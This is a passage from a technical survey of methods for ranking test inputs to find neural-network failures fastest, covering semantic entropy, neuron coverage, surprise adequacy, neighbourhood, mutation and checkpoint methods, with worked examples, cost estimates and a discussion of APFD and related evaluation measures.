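$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

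where $c$ is a group and $s$ an answer in it.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" four times, "It is Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. It is then asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" five times and "Sydney" five times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.28 for France and 0.69 for Australia, so the model would rank as less certain about France. Grouping the answers by meaning lowers France to 0.33 and leaves Australia at 0.69, so the model would rank as less certain about Australia. Grouping is trivial for multiple-choice questions, because answers with the same letter belong together.

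A single answer doesn't show how unsure the model is, because it doesn't show how much probability the model gives to other meanings. Sampling several answers still doesn't reveal confident errors. A model that has learned something false may repeat it ten times out of ten, which gives a semantic entropy of zero, the same as for a correct answer it repeats every time.

Generating the extra answers takes much more computation. For 10,000 questions of 200 tokens each, with answers of 800 tokens, one answer per question takes 10 million tokens. Ten answers per question take 82 million, because the model can process each question once and reuse the result but has to generate each answer separately. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about eight hours of chip time instead of one. Grouping free-text answers by meaning adds more work, since ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair may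 need a check in both directions.

Liu and colleagues reduce this cost by having a smaller model generate the ten answers. Using the large model's own semantic entropy is worthwhile only if labelling a test input costs more than running the large model several extra times.

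## Ranking tests by activity inside the network

A softmax output is the end of a computation that can involve thousands or millions of neurons, the network's computing units. Two images can produce the same softmax output after very different activity in the earlier layers, so that activity may help identify failures that a ranking by softmax output would miss. Several groups of methods therefore rank tests by their activations, the numbers that individual neurons output for a given input. Like rankings by softmax output, these methods reduce the number of tests that need labels, but the network must still run on every test.

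### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code a set of tests executes, because code that no test has reached may hide errors. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a counterpart for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. The paper used this measure to judge test images that its own program had generated. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers on neuron coverage and measures derived from it. Researchers now use coverage to judge whether a test set is thorough, to guide the generation of new inputs, and to choose which existing inputs to label.

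The variants differ in what a test must do to cover a target. The table uses Feng and colleagues' definitions and lists the number of targets in LeNet-5, the network they used for digits.

| Variant | How a test covers a target | Targets in LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation threshold (NAC) | It pushes a neuron's activation above a chosen value | 258 |
| Sections of the range (KMNC) | A neuron's activation falls in one of, say, 1,000 equal sections of its range during training | 258,000 |
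| Boundary (NBC) | It pushes a neuron's activation below or above that range | 516 |
| Upper boundary (SNAC) | It pushes a neuron's activation above that range | 258 |
| Top-k (TKNC) | It makes a neuron one of the $k$ most active in its layer | 258 |

Two methods turn coverage into a ranking. Total-coverage ordering ranks tests by how many targets each covers on its own. Additional-coverage ordering repeatedly picks the test that covers the most targets not yet covered. Suppose test A activates neurons 1 to 5, test B neurons 1 to 4, and test C neurons 6 and 7. Total coverage gives the order A, B, C, while additional coverage gives A, C, B because B activates no new neurons after A.

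Additional coverage favours variety, but it often reaches its maximum after only a few tests. Feng and colleagues found that 22 of the 10,000 MNIST test images covered every neuron that the whole set could push above a threshold of 0.75. Boundary coverage reached its maximum after 38 images, upper-boundary coverage after 35 and top-1 coverage after 86. With a threshold of 0, a single image activated all the neurons. Once coverage stops growing, the method has to order the thousands of remaining images by total coverage.

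For some variants, total coverage can't separate the tests either. Top-$k$ coverage counts the $k$ most active neurons in each layer, so every test gets the same score. When coverage counts sections of each neuron's activation range, a test can cover at most one section per neuron. Nearly every test does cover one for each neuron, so these tests also tie.

With sections, the additional ordering needed 8,814 of the 10,000 images to reach maximum coverage, so it could rank most of the set by the coverage each image added. The ordering is slow to compute, though. With $m$ targets and $n$ tests, each pick requires checking up to $mn$ entries, and ranking the whole set takes about $n$ picks, so the work grows as $mn^2$. For 258,000 targets and 10,000 images, that is about 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> checks. This was the coverage run that took over nine hours, and its normalised APFD was only 0.60.

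A more basic problem is that unusual or widespread activity doesn't necessarily mean the network's answer is wrong. When Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison, most coverage rankings scored about the same as a random order. Ranking film reviews by the 0.75 threshold gave an APFD of 26.5%. Reversing a ranking turns an APFD of $x$ into $1-x$, so the reversed list would have scored 73.5%, as good as DeepGini. But a tester without labels can't know whether to reverse the ranking. In tests by Li and colleagues, threshold coverage scored 28% on a set of encyclopedia texts and 67% on house numbers, so reversing it would have helped only on the texts.

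### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) objected that coverage counts neurons without measuring how far their activations lie from those seen in training. Their alternative, surprise adequacy, measures that distance. The activation trace of an input $x$, written $a(x)$, is the list of activations of the chosen neurons, usually those in one layer. If the network classes a test image as a cat, the method compares its trace with those of training images that the network also classes as cats, because an image may look ordinary among all the training images but odd for a cat.

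Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the test's trace. It places a small bell-shaped hump $K_H$ on each of them, averages the heights of the humps at $a(x)$, and takes the negative logarithm:

$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} K_H\big(a(x)-a(t)\big)\right)$$

Here $T_c$ is the set of training inputs that the network assigns to the predicted class $c$, and $H$ sets the width of the humps. A test far from every hump gets a high score. LSA also works for networks that predict a number, such as a steering angle, with the whole training set in place of $T_c$.

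Distance-based surprise (DSA) applies only to classifiers. It finds the nearest training trace of the predicted class, $a(t_1)$, and then the trace of any other class that lies nearest to $a(t_1)$, called $a(t_2)$. The score is the ratio of the two distances:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x)-a(t_1)\rVert}{\lVert a(t_1)-a(t_2)\rVert}$$

If a test image is 3 units from the nearest cat image, and that cat image is 6 units from the nearest image of another class, the DSA score is 0.5. If the cat image were only 2 units from the other class, the score would be 1.5. DSA rises when a test is far from its own class or when the classes are close together.

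Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, added a cheaper version based on the Mahalanobis distance (MDSA). It summarises the traces of each class by their mean $\mu_c$ and their covariance matrix $S_c$, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together:

$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x) = \sqrt{(a(x)-\mu_c)^{T} S_c^{-1} (a(x)-\mu_c)}$$

The score is the distance from the centre of the class, relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose two neurons vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A deviation of 2 in the first neuron alone gives a score of 1, while the same deviation in the second alone gives 4. A single centre describes a class poorly if its members form separate groups, so some later variants divide the traces into clusters and measure the distance within each cluster.

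#### Time and memory

LSA and DSA compare each test with stored training traces, so their running time grows with the number of tests multiplied by the number of training inputs. MNIST has 10,000 test images and 60,000 training images, which gives up to 600 million pairs. If each trace has 1,600 activations of 4 bytes, storing the training traces takes 384 megabytes. Processing many tests at once is faster but needs far more memory. With eight parallel processes handling 32 tests each, Weiss and Tonella calculate a worst-case peak of more than 98.3 gigabytes.

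MDSA goes through the training data once, and the time per test then doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Its memory use grows instead with the square of the number of activations. A covariance matrix for 1,600 activations has 2.56 million entries and takes about 10 megabytes per class, while one for 16,000 would take about a gigabyte.

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, reduced the computation needed for LSA and DSA by comparing tests with only a sample of the training data. For DSA, they also tried leaving out the most surprising training inputs, which may be mislabelled or atypical, and leaving out near-duplicates. On MNIST, the smaller samples gave comparable results much faster.

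They also found that surprise scores can change considerably when a developer retrains the same network from a different random start. The choice of layer matters too. In one of the original experiments, an altered image had a 0.99 chance of scoring higher than an ordinary one with the best layer, but a 0.82 chance with another layer of the same network.

#### From surprise to a ranking

The simplest ranking puts the most surprising tests first. Kim, Feldt and Yoo instead proposed surprise coverage, which divides the range of surprise scores into equal buckets and counts how many a test set fills. They wanted test sets to include inputs ranging from familiar to strange, because the most surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs.

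Surprise coverage has the same defect as neuron coverage when used to rank tests. Each test fills one bucket, so with 1,000 buckets it can rank at most 1,000 tests before the rest tie. On MNIST, Weiss and Tonella got an APFD of 92.5% by sorting on DSA directly, but only about 65% by filling buckets. DeepGini scored 98.2% on the same images. Published results for "surprise" can therefore depend heavily on which ordering the researchers used. Li and colleagues used buckets, and most of their surprise rankings scored close to 50%.

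Surprise can still be useful when labels are very expensive. Kim, Feldt and colleagues studied a Hyundai network that assigns every pixel of a road scene to a class such as lane, vehicle or road. People label such scenes by colouring in each object, which would cost roughly $300 to $600 per second of video at Google's public prices with three workers per image. By not labelling the least surprising inputs, the team could save up to half of the labelling cost with negligible error in the measured performance. This relies on the network usually being right about familiar scenes, and testers will miss the mistakes it makes on the scenes they skip.

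### Neighbourhood methods

Surprise adequacy, as first proposed, uses the classes that the network predicts for its training inputs. Testers can also use the true labels, which are available from training, to detect when a test input resembles training examples of a different class from the one the network predicts for it.

#### DATIS

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, built the method DATIS on this idea. It finds the $k$ training inputs whose late-layer features are closest to those of the test. Each neighbour then votes for its true class, and closer neighbours have more weight. As Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSel*, write it, the support for class $c$ is

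$$p^*_c(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in N_k(x)} e^{-\lVert z(x)-z(t)\rVert^2/\tau}\;\mathbb{1}[y(t)=c]}{\sum_{t \in N_k(x)} e^{-\lVert z(x)-z(t)\rVert^2/\tau}}$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours, $z$ stands for the features, $y(t)$ is the neighbour's label, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y(t)=c]$ is 1 if the neighbour belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The uncertainty score is the support for the strongest other class divided by the support for the predicted class.

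Suppose a network classes an image as a cat, and its three nearest training images are a dog with 0.6 of the total weight and two cats with 0.3 and 0.1. The support is 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, so the score is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A score above 1 means that the labelled neighbours favour a different class from the network's choice. The calculation does not use the softmax output, so the score would still be 1.5 if the network wrongly gave cat a probability of 99%.

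DATIS then removes tests close to ones it has already selected, since near-copies probably expose the same fault. This step makes DATIS a selection method, so Li and colleagues had to leave the step out to compare it with full rankings. *VLAMotor* (2026) applies a similar procedure to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It adds up each shortlisted test's distances to its nearest neighbours on the shortlist and treats the test as redundant if the total is small. If too few tests remain to fill the budget, it adds the most uncertain of those left over.

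The weak point of DATIS's score is that the support always adds up to 1, however far away the neighbours are. If all the nearest training images are cats, an image classed as a cat scores 0, even if it looks nothing like any of them.

#### DuFP, step by step

DuFP, a 2026 method by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind DATIS), combines a comparison between classes with a measure of how well a test fits its predicted class.

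1. Run the network on all the training inputs and record the activations in the penultimate layer, the last one before the raw class scores. Scale each list of activations to length 1 and group the lists by true label.
2. Do the same for each test, and measure its distance to the $k_c$-th nearest training example of every class $c$. The number $k_c$ is a fixed share $\eta$ of the class, so that large and small classes are comparable. With the recommended setting, a training set of 60,000 images in ten equal classes gives a $k_c$ of about 7.
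3. Turn each distance $r_c$ into a density, meaning the share of the class within that distance divided by the volume it occupies:

$$\hat f(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d\, r_c(z)^d}$$

Here $z$ is the test's scaled features, $d$ is the number of features, and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions.

4. Multiply each density by the class's share of the training data, $\pi_c$, to find how probable each class is given the test's position. The ambiguity score compares the strongest competitor $c^*$ with the predicted class $\hat c$:

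$$s_{\mathrm{amb}} = \frac{\hat f(z \mid c^*)\,\pi_{c^*}}{\hat f(z \mid \hat c)\,\pi_{\hat c}}$$

5. Compute the atypicality score, which is high where the predicted class has few training examples:

$$s_{\mathrm{atyp}} = \frac{1}{\hat f(z \mid \hat c)}$$

6. Take the logarithm of both scores, rescale each to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and add them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality. Sort the tests from the highest total to the lowest.

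When all classes are the same size, the volumes and the exponent $d$ cancel out in the rescaling. Ambiguity then depends only on the ratio of the distances to the predicted class and its competitor, and atypicality depends only on the distance to the predicted class. The table shows the calculation for three invented tests.

| Test | Distance to predicted class | Distance to competitor | Ambiguity, rescaled | Atypicality, rescaled | Combined |
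|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside its class | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the boundary | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Far from both classes | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The first and third tests tie on ambiguity because both are twice as far from the competitor as from the predicted class. Atypicality alone ranks the boundary test well below the distant one. The combined score ranks the boundary test first and the distant one second.

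The same pattern appears in the "two moons" dataset used by Li and colleagues, a standard dataset of points in two crescents. Ambiguity, like softmax uncertainty, misses failures far from both crescents. Atypicality is high there but underestimates the risk near the boundary between the classes, where a point can be close to many examples of the predicted class and still belong to the other. The combined score is low on the crescents and high both between and beyond them, so a misclassified point in the middle of the other class's crescent would still get a low score.

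In most of Li and colleagues' experiments, the best results came from a mixture that gave ambiguity the most weight. They chose the weight of 0.2 for atypicality by testing on a tenth of the training data, which they had set aside. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, the same procedure gave a weight of only 0.01, because each class had few examples spread over many features. They recommend choosing the weight again for a new kind of data, or for data with many classes and few examples per class. Replacing their density estimate with a single bell curve per class, or with any of three other estimates, lowered the APFD. DuFP came first in 14 of 18 settings in the team's own comparison.

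Most of the computation goes into extracting features and searching for neighbours. A developer can extract the training features once and reuse them, but every new test needs its own search. For one text dataset with 70,000 tests and 560,000 training examples, a direct search compares about 39 billion pairs.

### Sensitivity and activation graphs

A test's activity can also be informative without any training data to compare it with. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, make a slightly altered copy $x'$ of each image $x$, for instance by rotating or blurring it. Their method, NSS, runs the network on both and adds up how much the activations change:

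$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_i \lvert N_i(x) - N_i(x')\rvert$$

where $N_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. In their example with two neurons, the changes are 0.1 and 0.1 for one image, 0 and 0 for the next, 0.1 and 0.2 for the third, and 0.1 and 0.05 for the last. The totals are 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.15, so the third image comes first. The reasoning is that a harmless change should hardly affect a network that has learned the image's class well.

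To save time, NSS adds up the reactions of only the 10% of neurons that react most strongly overall. It needs two forward passes per image instead of one. In one experiment on digits, NSS chose 5% of the images, and 81.8% of those were failures. But the team made the test images by shifting, rotating, blurring and otherwise altering ordinary ones, which may favour a method that measures sensitivity to such changes. NSS was much worse than DeepGini at ranking failures on Li and colleagues' unaltered image sets.

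*ActGraph* (2022) uses the connections between neurons as well as their activations. For each test, it builds a graph of the neurons in the last four layers, linked by arrows whose strengths depend on the network's weights and the neurons' activations. In the paper's examples, a correctly classified digit had strong links to only one class in the final layer, while misclassified digits had strong links to both the right class and the wrong one.

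For each neuron, ActGraph adds up the strengths of the incoming arrows and combines the total with those of connected neurons. A separate program based on decision trees then learns to predict from these numbers which inputs the network gets wrong. It learns from validation data, which are labelled examples kept apart from the training data, so ActGraph needs some labels before it can rank inputs.

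### What the tester must have access to

All these methods need activations from inside the model under test, and most also need data that its developer may not share.

| Method | Data needed besides the tests and their activations |
|---|---|
| Threshold and top-k coverage | none |
| Section and boundary coverage | each neuron's range of activations on the training data |
| Surprise adequacy | training inputs, or the mean and covariance for MDSA |
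| DATIS and DuFP | training inputs and their labels |
| NSS | an altered copy of each test |
| ActGraph | the network's weights and labelled validation data |

A company that sells access to a language model through an interface normally returns text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but not the activations, so testers cannot use any of these methods on the model. Testers who run a model with downloadable weights on their own hardware can read its activations, but developers seldom publish the full training data, which DATIS, DuFP and most forms of surprise adequacy require. *DANDI* (2025), which looks for a substitute for the training data, calls the need for that data the major weakness of surprise adequacy.

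MDSA is a partial exception, because once a developer has computed the mean and covariance of the activations for each class, testers can score new inputs without the training data. They still need the activations for those inputs, and for a model that writes text, someone would first have to decide what to use in place of classes.

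## Ranking tests by repeated runs and learned predictors of failure

A model's answer to a test input is more likely to be wrong if a small disturbance changes it. Several methods therefore alter the model or the input and measure how much the output changes. A simple example is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units. Other methods feed such measurements into a separate program trained on labelled examples to predict failures. Nearly all of these methods reduce the number of labels needed but require running the model more often.

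### Altering the model and the input

Programmers sometimes check a set of tests by planting small errors in copies of a program, called mutants, and counting how many mutants fail the tests. PRIMA, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2021, adapts this idea to neural networks. It alters both the network and the test input, and compares the resulting predictions with the original one. If 60 of 100 altered versions give a different class for one image and only 3 of 100 do so for another, the first image probably lies closer to a boundary between classes. PRIMA trains a ranking model on such measurements from labelled inputs, so that the more informative alterations get more weight than they would in a simple count.

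Zheng, Chen and Jin (2023) report in *CertPri* that PRIMA outperforms rankings by softmax output by 10% on average but takes more than 100 times as long to run. They also note that its ranking model depends on the size and balance of the labelled data. The input alterations must also suit the data. Rotation, for example, makes sense for photographs but not for tables of incomes. A tester without access to the network's weights can alter only the inputs.

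CertPri itself needs no labelled failures. It estimates how far an input would have to move before the network became more confident in the answer it already gives. In Zheng and colleagues' account, correctly classified inputs are already stable, so moving them further takes a large change, while a small change is enough for many misclassified ones. CertPri therefore puts the inputs with the smallest movement first. If the predicted class has probability $p$, the target probability is

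$$p^* = \min\{\,p\,[1+\log(1+p)],\; 1\,\}$$

and the input must move at least

$$\gamma = \frac{p^* - p}{L}$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gap between $p^*$ and $p$ can change near the input. A probability of 0.5 gives a target of about 0.70, so with $L = 2$ the input has to move by at least 0.1.

The value of $L$ is unknown, so CertPri samples random points around the input, computes the rate of change at each, and estimates the maximum from a distribution of extreme values. Every sampled point needs a forward pass and, if the tester has access to the network, a backward pass. The "certifiable" bound is only as reliable as this estimate, and it applies to the distance, not to whether the answer is wrong.

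Zheng and colleagues tested CertPri on 50 combinations of data, model and setting, including networks that predict a number, and report an average improvement of 54% over competing methods. But 24 of the 50 included images altered by an attack, and in 12 of those the attack targeted rankings by surprise, confidence or mutation, so the average probably overstates CertPri's advantage on ordinary data.

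### Comparing predictions across training checkpoints

*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces NCIP, a method that ranks tests by how much a network's predictions differ between its checkpoints, the copies saved during training. The name refers to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. Examples of the same class cluster together in the network's last layers, and the classes spread out until the angle between any two is about the same.

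1. Score the geometry of each checkpoint. The last layer has one list of weights for each class, which can be treated as a direction. NCIP computes the cosine of the angle between every pair of directions and takes the standard deviation of these cosines. Three classes at 0°, 120° and 240° score 0, because all the angles are equal. Moving the second class to 90° raises the score to about 0.36.
2. Choose 30 checkpoints. NCIP leaves out the first tenth of training and starts with the final checkpoint. It then repeatedly adds the checkpoint whose score is farthest from the nearest score already chosen. If the final checkpoint scores 0.10 and the others score 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40, it adds 0.40 first and 0.20 next. The chosen set therefore covers a range of geometries, not just the most regular ones.
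3. Run every test through all the chosen checkpoints and compare their softmax outputs with that of the final checkpoint $T$. The total variation distance, averaged over the set $S$ of checkpoints, is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(x) = \frac{1}{2|S|}\sum_{m \in S}\sum_{c}\left|p_c^{(m)}(x) - p_c^{(T)}(x)\right|$$

where $p_c^{(m)}(x)$ is the probability that checkpoint $m$ gives class $c$. If the final checkpoint gives (0.9, 0.1) and an earlier one gives (0.6, 0.4), the distance between them is 0.3.

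4. Add the margin score of the final checkpoint, which is high when its top two classes are nearly tied. NCIP first converts both scores to standard deviations above or below their average over the test set, so that they count equally. Tests with the highest totals come first.

NCIP uses no labels and no training data. Liu and colleagues tested it on five image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) and two text datasets (IMDB film reviews and AG News), with two networks for each. Their measure, RAUC, is the area under the curve of failures found, divided by the area for a perfect order. They report gains of 1.5% to 16.6% over the whole ranking and 4.9% to 20.6% over the first 500 tests. NCIP had the highest score over the whole ranking for 13 of the 14 networks. Its average score over all 14 was 0.909, compared with 0.883 for DeepGini, so the typical gain was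 closer to the bottom of the reported range.

Checkpoint disagreement alone averaged 0.885, almost the same as DeepGini. Choosing checkpoints by their geometry raised the average to 0.903, and adding the margin raised it to 0.909. More than half of the gain from the geometric choice came from a single network for film reviews, whose score rose from 0.715 to 0.851. On images altered by attacks, NCIP averaged 0.937, second to TDPR's 0.946. TDPR also tracks each test's predictions through training, but it learns from labelled examples which patterns predict failure.

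NCIP has to run every test 30 times before it can rank any of them, so it can save labels but makes a shortage of computing time worse. Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend it for regression testing, where running every test after each change is often infeasible. For 10,000 inputs, NCIP needs 300,000 forward passes, compared with 10,000 for DeepGini or for running the full test once. With the large image network ResNet-152 on TinyImageNet, scoring the tests took 374 seconds, against 19 for simple uncertainty scores, plus a one-time 148 seconds to choose the checkpoints. For the 70-billion-parameter language model in the earlier cost example, 30 runs of the test would take about 29 hours of chip time instead of one. At two bytes per parameter, the 30 checkpoints would fill 4.2 terabytes.

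Outside testers rarely have a model's training checkpoints. For language models, Liu and colleagues used only checkpoints from fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data. They tested two small models, GPT-2 and OPT-125m, and counted an output as a failure if it overlapped too little with a reference text. NCIP ranked first on OPT-125m, scoring 0.706, and scored 0.587 on GPT-2, close to the best method.

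### Predictors trained on labelled failures

A tester who already has some labelled inputs can train a program to predict failures. Each training example consists of signals such as the entropy of the network's softmax output, marked 1 if the network got the input wrong and 0 if not. The program then estimates the chance of failure for every unlabelled input, and the tester starts with the inputs most likely to fail.

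The examples should not come from the data used to train the model under test, because the model makes fewer mistakes on that data than on new inputs. Developers can usually use a labelled validation set instead, but an accurate model provides few failures to learn from.

*TestRank* (2021) combines the model's output for a test with information from similar inputs. It links similar inputs, including some with known labels, in a graph and uses a graph neural network to summarise each test's neighbours. Graph neural networks classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other, partly from their neighbours. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization*, argue that TestRank does not suit testing models that are themselves graph neural networks, because the information about neighbours would come from the model being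 tested.

#### Ranking items in a graph

GraphRank combines signals from the model under test with signals that do not depend on it. For the independent signals, it trains a small separate network to classify items from their own features, ignoring the links between them, and records how uncertain that network is about each item. It also counts each item's links. From the model under test, it takes the softmax output, its entropy and DeepGini score, and the entropy of the average output over ten dropout runs. Because failures tend to occur near other failures, it also averages each signal over the item's neighbours, keeping the original values. A set of many small decision trees then estimates each item's chance of failure from these signals.

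GraphRank learns first from labelled validation data and then from the tests. It divides the labelling budget into ten equal rounds and retrains the program after each, so the labels from one round improve the choice of tests in the next.

Yang and colleagues measured the share of chosen items that were failures, averaged over budgets from a tenth of the number of failures to the full number. On three large graphs with four networks each, GraphRank averaged 69.1%, NodeRank 66.1% and DeepGini 61.8%. NodeRank is an earlier method that, like PRIMA, builds mutants of the model and the input and learns from the changes. GraphRank came first in 11 of the 12 cases, but its lead over NodeRank was not statistically significant.

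GraphRank's lead also depends on the rounds of feedback. Without them, it fell behind NodeRank in 9 of the 12 cases. When Yang and colleagues put NodeRank's own signals into their framework, the average rose by 5.5 points, so much of the benefit may come from learning during the test rather than from GraphRank's particular signals. GraphRank is faster than NodeRank, which has to retrain altered copies of the model. On a graph of 2.4 million products, GraphRank took 1,643 seconds, compared with 5,819 for NodeRank and 430 for dropout alone.

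The team also got good results on smaller graphs and on two graphs whose linked items often belong to different classes. But they trained a new ranker for each graph and network, and did not test whether a ranker trained on one model's failures can find another model's failures.

#### Learning from a copy of the model

In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) aim to run the model under test less often, using only its answers. They train a small network to imitate those answers, which requires no labelled failures, and add more examples where the two networks disagree. They then make mutants of the small network, for instance by adding noise to its weights, and run candidate tests on them. After each mutant, they use a statistical check to decide whether to select the test, discard it or try another mutant. The tests selected earliest rank first.

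Rahman and Eisty tested their method with two image networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using images altered by two kinds of attack. The method found the largest share of failures in 12 of 24 settings and a smaller share than random selection in 8. Its APFD was always between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as for a random order. These results do not support their description of the method as consistently better than the others. Two of the reported shares of failures found, both for competing methods, are above 1, which is impossible under the paper's definition.

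The method may also have saved few runs. Random subsets of the same size contained at least 76% of the failures in every setting, which suggests that the method selected most of the available images.

#### Finding what an update has broken

A developer who retrains a model may want to find the inputs that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *RiskBlend* ranks tests for this purpose with four signals, which Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, define as follows:

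- History: how close the test is to a validation example that the update is known to have broken.
- Prediction shift: how far the predicted probability moved between versions.
- Boundary shift: whether the predicted class changed, or the probability moved while close to the point where it would change.
- Neighbourhood change: how much the 15 nearest training examples differ between the versions' training sets.

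RiskBlend ranks a labelled validation set by each signal separately, then weights each signal in proportion to the square of its APFD. If there were only two signals, with APFDs of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.81 / 1.17 and 0.36 / 1.17, or about 69% and 31%.

Srinivasan and Raphael evaluated RiskBlend on four tables of records (bank marketing, incomes, hospital readmissions and credit card defaults), with five types of classifier, none of them a neural network, and four kinds of update. RiskBlend had the highest average APFD in all 80 combinations, with means of 0.956, 0.945, 0.924 and 0.860 on the four datasets. On credit card defaults it beat DeepGini by 0.22. The tests were new records from the same datasets, and the weights were specific to each dataset, classifier and update.

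The competing methods used only the new version, which put them at a large disadvantage. If the old version got an input right and the new one gets it wrong, the predicted class must have changed, so a tester can rule out every input whose predicted class stayed the same. Srinivasan and Raphael did not compare RiskBlend with a ranking that puts inputs with changed predictions first.

A rough calculation suggests that this simple ranking would do about as well. Suppose an update breaks a share $f$ of the inputs and repairs the same share. The changed predictions then fill the first $2f$ of the list, and the broken ones are at position $f$ on average, which gives an APFD of about $1-f$. The updates broke about 3.6% of inputs in the bank data and 14% in the credit card data, so the simple ranking would score about 0.964 and 0.860. RiskBlend scored 0.956 and 0.860. RiskBlend's ablation also supports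 this, since removing boundary shift hurt the results most, while removing prediction shift slightly improved them.

### When extra passes are worth paying for

Extra passes are worth paying for when a label costs much more than the additional runs. Suppose a method needs $m$ extra passes on each of $N$ inputs, at a price $r$ per pass, and finds the same number of failures with $\Delta$ fewer labels at a price $\ell$ each. It saves money if

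$$\ell\,\Delta > r\,m\,N.$$

If the method also needs new labels to train a predictor, their cost belongs on the right-hand side.

The table applies this to a method with 29 extra passes per input, as in NCIP. It assumes $2.50 per hour of computing, ordinary labels that take five seconds at $20 per hour, and specialist labels that take 12 minutes at $100 per hour. Srinivasan and Raphael say a doctor needs 10 to 15 minutes to check one prediction about a hospital patient. The agent's price is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt.

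| Model and test set | Cost of extra passes | Cost per label | Labels it must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 on TinyImageNet | $0.25 | $0.03 | 9 |
| 70-billion-parameter language model, 10,000 questions | $70 | $20 | 4 |
| Agent, 1,000 tasks | $53,360 | $20 | 2,668 |

Even a slightly better ranking could pay for itself with the image network and the language model, but the agent's extra runs cost more than the $20,000 needed to label all 1,000 tasks.

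## How rankings are compared and which find failures fastest

A ranking that takes a lot of computation is worth using only if it finds enough more failures than one that takes little. Published scores can be misleading here because papers use different measures, and APFD, the usual measure in software testing, depends on the accuracy of the model under test.

### Why raw APFD scores are hard to compare

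The upper limit on APFD mentioned earlier follows from the positions in a perfect ranking, where the $k$ failures fill the first $k$ of $n$ places. These positions add up to $k(k+1)/2$, so

$$\mathrm{APFD}_{\max} = 1-\frac{k+1}{2n}+\frac{1}{2n} = 1-\frac{f}{2},$$

where $f = k/n$ is the failure rate. A ranking can therefore reach 0.995 for a model that fails on 1% of its inputs, but only 0.80 for one that fails on 40%.

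Feng and colleagues' rescaling, from 0 for the worst order to 1 for the best, corrects for this. Since the worst order has an APFD of $f/2$, the rescaled score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{APFD}-f/2}{1-f}.$$

The result equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure ranks above a randomly chosen correct input. Machine-learning researchers call this the area under the ROC curve. Hu and colleagues surveyed 46 works on finding failures, and this was the most common measure, used in eleven of them. APFD was used in eight.

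The table applies the rescaling to DeepGini's results on four clean test sets from the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues.

| Test set | Model's accuracy | DeepGini's APFD | Highest possible APFD | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (encyclopedia texts) | 99.0% | 90.7% | 99.5% | 91.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.4% | 88.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs) | 88.8% | 86.9% | 94.4% | 91.6% |
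| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 80.3% | 77.2% | 90.2% | 83.8% |

By raw APFD, DeepGini did worse on ImageNet-100 than on DBPedia or SVHN. After rescaling, ImageNet-100 is its best result of the four.

Byun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues instead divide APFD by the score of a perfect order, so a perfect order always scores 1. But a random order then scores about $1/(2-f)$, which increases with the failure rate $f$. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a random order scored 0.528 for a CIFAR-10 network with 95.5% accuracy and 0.650 for a TinyImageNet network with 54.8% accuracy. Weiss and Tonella, and Li and colleagues, report raw APFD, which is fair for comparing methods on the same model and test set but not across models.

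### Scores at a fixed budget

Yang and colleagues object that APFD scores the whole list, although a tester with a small budget labels only the top of it. Suppose 4 of 100 inputs are failures. One ranking puts them at positions 1, 2, 59 and 60, and another at positions 29 to 32. The positions add up to 122 in both rankings, so both have an APFD of 0.70. A tester who can label only ten inputs finds two failures with the first ranking and none with the second.

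Test-relative coverage (TRC) divides the number of failures found by the most that the budget allows. For a budget of $b$ labels,

$$\mathrm{TRC}(b) = \frac{\text{failures found}}{\min(b,\,k)}.$$

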